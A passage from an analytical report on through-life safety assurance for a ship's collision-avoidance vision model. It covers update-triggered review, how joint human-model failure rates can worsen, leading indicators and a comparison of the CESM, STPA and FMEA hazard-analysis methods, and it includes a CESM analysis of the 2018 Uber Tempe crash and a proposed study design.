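DNV would connect the pipeline and the assurance case in both directions. Events such as a retrained model, a drop in performance or new test data trigger a review of the claims they affect, and the claims determine what the pipeline measures. If the case relies on the model finding small boats in fog, the pipeline must report the model's performance on that task separately, because a good overall average could hide a poor result there. The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, which covers robots and autonomous systems, similarly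 has engineers identify and monitor assumptions in the case that safety depends on and that could stop being true. On the ship, these assumptions would include clean lenses and a qualified officer with no other duties.

Somebody still has to find the claims that a change affects. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) tag the parts of a safety argument and express each piece of evidence as a number or a logical formula. A query then shows which evidence a change has made invalid. Their example is the vision-based emergency brake of a factory vehicle. On the ship, a query for the vision model would return the detection tests and the trials of the whole ship, but not the turning trials.

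Such tools tend to flag more of a case than a change has affected, as Cârlan, Gallina and Soima found in *Safety Case Maintenance*, a review of 26 approaches from papers published between 2000 and 2020. A reviewer who receives 50 flagged claims after every small update may start to dismiss them, as officers dismiss false alarms.

DNV's article lists questions that a team should be able to answer after a change, including which evidence it can reuse, but gives no procedure for answering them and no results from a team that has tried. The arrangement also misses some changes on the ship. The supplier runs the pipeline, which produces no event when an officer takes on engine-room duties or stops looking out of the window. The company therefore has to add its own triggers, such as a new duty roster, a new port or a date for measuring the officers again.

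### How a better model can make the ship less safe

Version 5 never misses a boat in clear air but does slightly worse than version 4 in fog. The table uses the invented figures from the joint-failure example, in which a tenth of encounters happen in fog and the officers are already used to version 4.

| | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 5, with more reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses in fog | 15% | 16% | 16% |
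| Model misses in clear air | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Model's average miss rate | 1.95% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Officer misses in fog, when the model has missed | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Officer misses in clear air, when the model has missed | 5% | – | – |
| Both miss, as a share of all encounters | 0.92% | 0.96% | 1.12% |

In 10,000 encounters, version 4 misses 45 boats in clear air, and the officer spots about 43 of them. Version 5 detects all 45, but this helps only with the two that the officer also missed. In fog, version 5 misses ten more boats than version 4, and the officer also misses six of those. The supplier can accurately report 18% fewer misses by the model, but the number of boats missed by both the model and the officer rises from 92 to 96.

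Officers may then rely on the model more, because they see fewer of its mistakes. With version 4 they catch about 103 mistakes in 10,000 encounters, including 43 in clear air. With version 5 they catch 64, all in fog. An officer who hasn't caught a mistake all summer may look out less when the fog arrives. If officers come to overlook 70% of the boats that the model misses in fog, 112 boats will go unnoticed by both the model and the officer, 21% more than with version 4.

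An update can also do harm by making mistakes in cases the previous version got right. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who learns over a year that she can trust a system's advice about elderly patients. If an update improves the system's overall accuracy but makes it worse for those patients, she will trust it where she shouldn't. The paper proposes measuring how compatible an update is with what users have learned, and weighing that against accuracy. The company could ask for a list of the test boats that version 4 reported and version 5 missed, which can be long even if the two versions have identical miss rates.

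*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an update may need only local re-assurance if it preserves the component's interface contract. Version 5 could easily meet that condition, because it still supplies a bearing, a range and a score for each object, and its average miss rate has improved. The contract would need a separate limit on the miss rate in fog to catch this problem, and meeting that limit would still not involve checking the officers.

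### From a new release to a decision

The top claim names version 4, so the release of version 5 triggers a review straight away. Version 4 stays aboard while the company goes through its evidence:

| Evidence | Still valid? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Turning trials at 10 knots | Yes | Nothing, because the rudder and the ship's handling haven't changed |
| Coastal radar records of boats dead ahead | Yes | Check that they still cover the ship's route |
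| Test approaches for the vision model | The recordings are, but the results aren't | Run the recordings through version 5, unless the supplier has trained on them |
| Officers' response times in the simulator | Partly | Repeat some of the tests, since the new reports may flicker more |
| Officers' miss rates | No | Measure them again, because the old figures apply to boats that version 4 missed |
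| Trials of the whole ship | No | Repeat them first where the two versions differ most |

The Evidential Tool Bus framework limits the rechecking needed after a change by tracking dependencies. According to *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024), software reruns the checks that a change affects directly, and may skip the checks that depend on them if the results stay the same. With a learned component, the company has to be careful about what counts as the same, because the old and new versions may both find 992 of 1,000 boats but miss a different eight.

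*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes automating the upkeep of low-impact claims and leaving high-stakes ones to people. On the ship, software can run 1,000 recordings overnight. An analyst then decides which claims to reopen, and an assessor with no stake in the purchase checks that decision. The operations director accepts or refuses the update.

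On these figures the director should refuse version 5, because the joint failure rate rises even before reliance grows. Using version 5 in clear air and version 4 in fog would reduce the boats missed by both the officer and the model from 92 to 90 in 10,000 encounters. That is a small gain for the work of teaching officers the weaknesses of two models, and they might still rely more on the model in fog.

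If a later version looks better, the company could install it on one ship first. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends this kind of staged roll-out. It limits the harm from a bad update but is a poor way to detect a small rise in failures. Version 5 raises joint failures in fog from 9% to 9.6% of encounters. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the company would need to record about 37,000 encounters in fog with each version. It therefore has to look for such differences in recordings and simulator trials before the update goes to sea.

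The company should also decide in advance when to restrict the ship. Its rules might be:

- If the crew finds an unapproved version aboard, the ship doesn't rely on the model in fog until they have restored the approved one.
- If a safety measurement passes its limit, the ship sails at no more than 8 knots in fog, with a second lookout, until the review ends.
- The master can stop relying on the model at any time without asking the company.

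Software can warn the master that part of the case no longer holds, but Wei and colleagues insist that software that evaluates a case must not take control of the system.

Going back to version 4 won't immediately bring back the officers' old habits. If version 5 has been in use for six months and officers now overlook 70% of the boats that the model misses in fog, the joint failure rate with version 4 would be about 1.07%, compared with 0.92% before the update. The second lookout should stay until the company has measured again how often officers overlook these boats.

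### Warnings before an accident

Collisions are too rare to show in time that the case is no longer valid. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, recommends that regulators of automated vehicles combine lagging indicators, which count harm, with leading indicators, which can warn of it beforehand. UL 4600, the American standard for self-driving vehicles, requires safety performance indicators for continuously checking the safety case, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024).

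Denney and Pai define an indicator as a metric with a threshold over a stated exposure. "Few close passes" is therefore not yet an indicator, but "no more than two passes within 300 metres in 100 hours of fog" is. Some leading indicators for the ship, with invented limits, are:

| Indicator | Limit | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that officers confirm within four seconds | 10 in 100 proposals | Officers look out before they confirm |
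| Objects that vanish and come back as new ones | 2 in 100 reports in fog | Reports stay steady |
| Vessels on shore radar that the model never reported | 1 in 100 | The model reports vessels in time |
| Passes within 300 metres | 2 in 100 hours of fog | The whole ship keeps clear |

People may change their behaviour once they know about an indicator. If the company questions every officer who confirms within four seconds, some will just wait five seconds before pressing the button. An observer on the bridge can check whether officers look up before confirming.

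Near-miss reports can describe things that no sensor records, such as an officer who starts to turn the wrong way and corrects it. But the number of reports is hard to interpret. Suppose officers file 12 reports in spring and four in summer, while shore radar shows 15 close passes in each season. The officers have probably become less willing to report, and the company should find out whether somebody got into trouble for an earlier report. It should also invite reports from people in small boats, who may be the only ones who know that the ship nearly hit them.

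Indicators cover only what somebody thought to measure. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Complex Systems v1* (2025) assumes that traditional techniques can't adequately analyse complex systems, partly because of emergent behaviour. It describes tools to replace or supplement those techniques throughout a system's life. Hobbs and Parsons (2025), in *Complex Systems Guidance*, report that surprises led to changes as the club's working group wrote the guidance and tried it on possible projects. A second version came out in 2026.

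The shipping company can also treat surprises at sea as triggers. Suppose an officer reports that false alarms become more common when another of the company's ships is near. Nothing in the CESM model explains this, so the analyst should look for a missing connection, even if every indicator is within its limit.

### Updates without notice

A supplier may change the model without telling its customers, by mistake or because it considers the change minor. If the model runs aboard, the ship's computer can calculate a checksum for the weights, the sharpening software and the threshold. This short code changes if any of them changes, so the crew compares it with the approved code before each voyage.

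Many language models run on the supplier's own computers, where the customer can't inspect the files. If the vision model ran there too, the company could send it the same 200 images every day and compare the scores. Tiny differences might come from the hardware, but larger ones would suggest an update. The set should include boats that score close to the alarm threshold, because a small change can make those disappear from the screen. A language model is harder to check because its answers can vary without any update. The company would have to compare many earlier answers with many later ones.

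### Evidence from operation

A dynamic assurance case takes in data from the working system, so the status of its claims can change during operation and not only at periodic reviews. Denney, Habli and Pai set out the idea in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015).

The published evidence for such cases still consists of prototypes, worked examples and simulations. Denney and Pai describe their software as a preliminary implementation, and Wei and colleagues' tool is also a prototype. *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases* (Diemert, 2026) presents a way to judge confidence in each new version of a case, evaluated with analyses and a case study. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) proposes dynamic cases for robots that work beside people and notes that practical applications remain scarce.

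Companies can already buy tools of this kind. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* presents one that updates the status of claims from safety indicators, but a product description isn't evidence that the tool prevents accidents. None of these works reports that a dynamic case revealed a dangerous change during operation that an ordinary review would have missed.

Monitoring has a much longer record than dynamic cases. Aviation, for example, has used safety performance indicators for years. Using an indicator to revise a judgement about a claim is still unproven. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint, without quantifying confidence in the probability of failure. Until better methods have a track record in service, the shipping company can keep its claims, indicators and triggers in a spreadsheet,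 with a named person responsible for each review.

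## Checking whether the approach finds what other methods miss

The shipping company has built its case on a CESM description of the ship. Most of the people involved would have been more familiar with a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), so the company should check whether using CESM helped it find anything that another method would have missed.

DNV claims that composition, environment, structure and mechanisms (CESM) are "necessary and sufficient" for modelling a complex system's behaviour. This could mean that every relevant fact about a system fits under one of the four headings, or that analysts who use the headings will find the relevant facts. DNV says CESM guarantees the right models for identifying every *kind* of hazard, but not that analysts will find every hazard.

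### Room for every fact

Almost any fact about what affects the ship fits under the headings because they are so broad. It can concern a part of the ship, something outside it, a relation or a process. But someone still has to notice the fact before recording it. Similarly, a logbook with columns for time, position and event has room for every close pass, but the officer can record only the ones they notice.

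It is less clear that the four headings are necessary. To predict the collision at 15 knots, an analyst has to know how far the vision model sees in fog, who waits for whom, and how long each step takes. She could instead record all of this in STPA's terms, as controllers, control actions and feedback, and would find the late turn just as well.

It would take experiments to show whether the headings help people find facts, and nobody seems to have published a controlled or comparative study of CESM. The nearest evidence concerns STPA, whose control structure can serve as CESM's agent model. Good results for STPA would support looking at interactions, but wouldn't show that analysts need Bunge's four elements to do it.

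### STPA and older methods at sea

Some of the most relevant comparisons come from dynamic positioning systems, which hold a vessel in place. For the two higher equipment classes, no single failure of an active component may cause the vessel to lose position. Most classification societies that certify such vessels require an FMEA to show this.

Rokseth, Utne and Vinnem, in *A systems approach to risk analysis of maritime operations* (2017), applied STPA to such a system to see whether it would widen the usual view of safety. Rokseth (2016), in *Verification of Dynamic Positioning Systems*, had presented findings from a comparison with an industry-standard FMEA:

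| Task | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Identify single failures that could cause an accident | Yes | Yes |
| Identify ways to lose position when nothing has failed | No | Yes |
| Analyse software and operators | No | Yes |
| Judge whether the requirements themselves are safe | No | Yes |
| Work without detailed design documents | No | Yes |
| Go through the design documents and check them against the requirements | Better suited | Less suited |

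According to *Deriving Verification Objectives and Scenarios for Maritime Systems*, by Rokseth, Utne and Vinnem, the 2017 study concluded that FMEA alone is not enough to ensure safety and that combining it with STPA is best.

Most of the "no" entries follow from the rules of FMEA, so they could be predicted without a case study. The comparison shows that STPA covers more kinds of hazard, but not how many of them a typical analyst would find. The study also covered only parts of one generic vessel.

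The wider coverage matters in practice because both technical and human or operational factors influenced most of the positioning accidents and incidents in an analysis cited by Rokseth and colleagues. However, they also cite a 2004 review in which Spouge concluded that FMEA may be suitable for verifying redundancy if analysts have enough guidance and the right objectives. Spouge also criticised existing practice for leaving out operators and managers ashore.

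*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis Applied to an Offshore Supply Vessel* (Abrecht, 2016) examines naval vessels that use dynamic positioning during escort operations. According to Rokseth and colleagues, Abrecht and Leveson compared the STPA results with an independent FMEA and fault tree analysis, and several safety concerns appeared only in the STPA. The independence of the analyses makes the comparison fairer, but Leveson invented STPA, and because each method was applied only once, the difference may have come from the analysts. An assessor would also want to know which concerns, if any, the older methods identified and STPA missed.

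### Whether analysts agree

If two teams using the same method produce very different lists, comparing one STPA team with one FMEA team reveals little about the methods. Adam Hulme, Paul Salmon and other human-factors researchers have measured the size of this problem.

In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton report on 30 expert analysts who used three systems-based methods to explain accidents. One was STAMP-CAST, which is based on the same theory as STPA. The others were AcciMap, which arranges causes by level from government down to equipment, and the newer AcciNet. The analysts spent 180 hours on the work, and the researchers made 360 comparisons between their results. Correlations were positive but weak to moderate for all three methods. Analysts agreed with one another significantly more when they used STAMP-CAST, but no method made them more consistent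 with their own earlier work.

These analysts were explaining accidents that had already happened. People trying to foresee accidents have less information, so they may well agree less. In a related test of STPA and two other risk assessment methods, people using STPA identified the most risks, but reliability and validity were again weak to moderate.

In such tests, validity usually means agreement with a list of hazards drawn up by experts. Suppose the experts list 40 hazards for the ship. One analyst lists 30, including 20 of the experts' hazards, and a second lists 90, including 25. The second analyst found five more of the experts' hazards, but also gave the company 65 other entries to check, compared with the first analyst's ten. Counting entries alone would make the second analyst look three times as good.

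The extra entries aren't necessarily mistakes. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon describe a test in which experts reviewed these "false alarms" and judged that some might be credible risks. Scoring against a reference list can therefore penalise an analyst for noticing something the experts overlooked.

In the same test, individuals did poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the participants' analyses. Pooling helps less when people tend to miss the same hazards. If each of five analysts has a 30% chance of finding any given hazard, independently of the others, together they will find about 83% of the hazards. But suppose half of the hazards are fairly obvious and each analyst has a 55% chance of finding any one of them, while the other half are obscure and the chance is only 5%. Each analyst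 still finds 30% on average, but the five together find only about 60%, including nearly all of the obvious hazards and fewer than a quarter of the obscure ones.

This matters when a company has to choose between a second method and a second team. With almost any method, more analysts will soon find the obvious hazards. A new method is worth paying for if it raises the 5%, and a comparison that only counts hazards can't show whether it does.

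Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, conclude that people need more evidence that systems-based methods work before they can use them with confidence. Salmon, in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, also reports a shortage of methods that can predict behaviour. DNV presents CESM as a framework for predicting how systems will behave, so it is claiming a capability for which the field has little evidence.

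### The Tempe crash under four headings

A different kind of check is to apply CESM to a real accident. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was a Volvo modified by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is detailed enough to fill in all four elements of CESM. Here the system is the car, its operator and the Uber group that ran the tests.

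**Composition**

- The car had radar, cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and one operator. It also had Volvo's own emergency braking.
- The group had 254 operators in Tempe but no safety division and no manager whose only job was safety.

**Environment**

- Herzberg crossed at night where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB found that methamphetamine had possibly impaired her judgement.
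- A brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path, although signs told people not to cross.
- Arizona didn't require companies to apply for approval before testing, and federal safety self-assessments were voluntary.

**Structure**

- The operator was the main protection in an emergency.
- Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever it was driving. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't decide which system to obey.
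- Supervisors could watch video of operators but rarely did.

**Mechanisms**

- Each time the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions.
- When it detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.
- The operator stopped watching the road, which the NTSB calls a typical effect of complacency about automation.

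The NTSB traced Uber's failings to an "inadequate safety culture". This is its broadest finding and the hardest to place, because a culture is not a part of the group, something outside it, a single relation or a single process. An analyst can enter the missing safety manager under composition, the weak supervision under structure and the habits that supervision allowed under mechanisms, but the finding that connects them has no entry of its own.

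### How the failures combined

The car's log and the video of the operator show what the two were doing at the same time:

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts that she is stationary or moving along the next lane | Looking down |
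| 1.5 | It plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision and starts the one-second delay | Looks up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Still travelling at 39 mph | Takes the wheel and steers left |

The car reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The delay worked as Uber had designed it, and it left the emergency to an operator who got no warning when the delay began. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. She was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber used to put a second person in each car, but stopped in autumn 2017 after simplifying the task of recording events, so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car.

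Uber's records showed no sign of trouble with this operator, who had never been reprimanded and had received a performance award a few months earlier. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked video of her before the crash. For 34% of the time the car was moving on the final trip, she was looking down towards where she had put her phone.

Removing the delay alone would have slowed the car only slightly before it hit Herzberg, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. The car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking and had only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39.

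Volvo's emergency braking could have helped much more. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real figures might be worse.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors. The CESM description doesn't rank causes this way, but it shows how many other protections Uber had removed by the time the operator looked down.

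### What an analyst could have known beforehand

Investigators working after a crash already know which facts mattered, so CESM should get credit for the Tempe findings only if an analyst could have reached them before the crash.

| Finding | Available before the crash | Could an analyst have reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| The software wasn't designed to consider jaywalkers | Operators often met jaywalkers and practised avoiding dummies that crossed the road | Yes, by comparing the training with the software design |
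| The alarm could come too late for the operator to act | Uber had chosen the delay and put the alarm after it | Yes, by adding up the times |
| One person watched the road, without Volvo's braking as a backup | Uber had made both changes itself | Yes, from its own decisions |
| Operators used their phones | Uber had caught 18 of them in 11 months, with infrequent checks | Yes, from its disciplinary records |
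| A new classification erased earlier positions | The software worked this way by design | Probably, by asking what happens when a classification changes |
| The classification would keep changing for a woman pushing a bicycle | Perhaps nothing | Only by testing |

This looks encouraging for CESM, but a real analyst would have had a much longer list, mostly of entries unrelated to the crash. Past incidents would also have been misleading, because someone who started from them would probably have worried more about sudden braking than about late braking. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, usually from behind. The stretch of road where Herzberg died had no record of pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years. This supports DNV's complaint about relying on experience, but it doesn't show that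 CESM would have led the analyst to the right entries.

Other methods could have reached most of the same findings. An STPA team would have asked when not braking is dangerous. Even an FMEA team could have listed "operator does not respond" if it had chosen to include people. In *Safety Verification for Autonomous Ships*, Rokseth, Haugen and Utne used STPA to identify a similar hazard in a ship design. If the ship requests a handover while avoiding a collision, the remote operator may be unable to find a safe course. They published this after the Tempe crash, so it doesn't prove that they foresaw the problem, but they could derive the hazard from the design.

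Uber already knew some of these facts. It had dismissed nine of the 18 operators caught using their phones and retrained the other nine, but it still left operators to work alone. Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew about the hazards before many well-known disasters but failed to act, for social, political and economic reasons. A better hazard analysis might have added little at Uber unless somebody with the power to stop the tests had been required to respond to it.

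The last row of the table is the most useful test of CESM. If an analyst had asked how the software classified unusual pedestrians, instead of just writing "detects people" under mechanisms, they might have tested it with somebody pushing a bicycle and seen the classifications change. CESM has a place for that question, but the analyst would still have had to think of it.

### A study that would settle the matter

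In a decisive study, independent teams would use different methods to analyse the same systems shortly before they entered service, and researchers would later check which teams had foreseen the incidents that occurred. The study would need several systems, such as ships, hospital tools and delivery robots. Some should have learned components and others should not, to show whether any advantage of CESM carries over to AI.

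The organisers would assign teams at random to one of five conditions:

- CESM
- STPA
- FMEA
- FMEA and STPA, with the time divided between them
- No set method

Every team would have the same number of people, documents, interviews and hours. The teams without a method are needed as a baseline because any engineers who study a ship for a week will find hazards. If the CESM teams did no better than this baseline, their findings would be attributed to the week of study rather than to CESM.

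Each team would submit a dated list of hazards before the system entered service. Each entry would have to be specific enough to turn out wrong, such as "the alarm sounds after the braking delay, so the operator has no time to respond". An entry like "the operator is distracted" would match too many accidents to be worth scoring. Teams would also rank their top 20 hazards, so that a team couldn't score well just by listing 500.

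Investigators who hadn't seen the lists would then collect incidents and near misses for two or three years. They would need sources that don't depend on the operators, such as shore radar for ships. Two judges who didn't know which method each team had used would separately decide whether a list covered each incident. The organisers should publish how often the judges agreed.

Keeping a list sealed would be unethical if it contained a hazard that could kill someone. But if the company fixes that hazard, the incident never happens and the team gets no credit for finding it. An independent panel should read every list at the start and report anything serious to the company. Before the company changes the design, testers could try to reproduce the hazard in a simulator, and the study could score confirmed hazards separately from incidents.

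The study would also have to be large. If FMEA teams foresaw 30% of incidents and CESM teams 50%, each method would need about 93 independent opportunities to foresee an incident for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing ten teams against the same ten incidents would not provide 100 independent opportunities, because an incident that is obvious to one team will often be obvious to the others, which is another reason to include several systems.

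The organisers should decide beforehand what each result would mean. If CESM teams foresaw more incidents than STPA teams, that would justify using the four headings. If the two did equally well and both beat FMEA, looking at interactions would help, but teams could use the headings or not, as they preferred. If the combination did best, as the work on ship positioning suggests it might, companies should keep their FMEAs and add to them. The study should also record which methods people were willing to use. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Lynas and Haight, set out to assess both this and effectiveness by comparing four methods, including STPA and a form of FMEA, in three mining cases.

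A quicker version could use systems that have already had little-known incidents. The organisers would give teams only the documents that existed before the incident and exclude anyone who recognised the case. The Tempe crash would not work because most people in the field know how it ended. DNV could train the CESM teams, but somebody with no stake in the method should choose the systems and judge the results.
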